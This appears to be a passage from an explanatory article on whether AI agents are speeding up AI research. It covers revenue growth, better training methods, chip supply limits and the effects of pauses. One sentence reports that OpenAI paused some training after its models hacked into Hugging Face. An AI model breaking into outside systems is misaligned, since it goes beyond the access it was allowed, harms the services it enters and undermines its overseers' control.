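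Wide reading plays a similar part. Agents couldn't program without it, but models had read trillions of tokens well before the acceleration began. Persistence seems to matter least. The unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent gains finished training between July and October 2026, so the company was relying on systems only weeks or months old. Saved checkpoints prevent lost work, but they already did that before 2025.

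AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to explain much of the recent acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the rest was due to AI.

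Better methods are harder to separate out, because the researchers and their agents are the ones who produce them. OpenAI's figures at least show that methods can matter more than size. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Nearly all the progress between them came from the later phases of training and from teaching models to reason at length. People made those advances, mostly before agents could do much of the work.

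### What could slow it down

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, though its view of the likely bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Obstacles are easier to see outside software. Inference Magazine expects experiments to limit the speed of progress in chip research, robotics and medicine. If developing a drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of laboratory work and trials, instant thinking would shorten the project by only 10%. Better ideas could help more than faster ones. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a model that raised the success rate to two in ten would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials.

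AI research needs few physical experiments, but it depends on chips made in factories. Dean expected the output of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold a year through 2027, limited by memory and packaging, and then only 1.25-fold a year, once AI had used up the spare capacity for making processors. With efficiency improving 1.35-fold a year, growth in newly made computing power would fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.7-fold. Growth has so far exceeded the forecast. Still, a new chip factory takes years to build, and more copies of an engineer can't speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete.

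Companies can also choose to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace, though they disagreed about how to achieve it, and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

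How much a pause slows progress depends on what it covers. If a company moving at twice its old pace stopped all research for a month, it would lose two months of progress at the old rate. If it stopped only its large training runs, people and agents could keep testing ideas on small models, and the next run would start with better methods. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that limit computing power for research, which would slow both people and agents.
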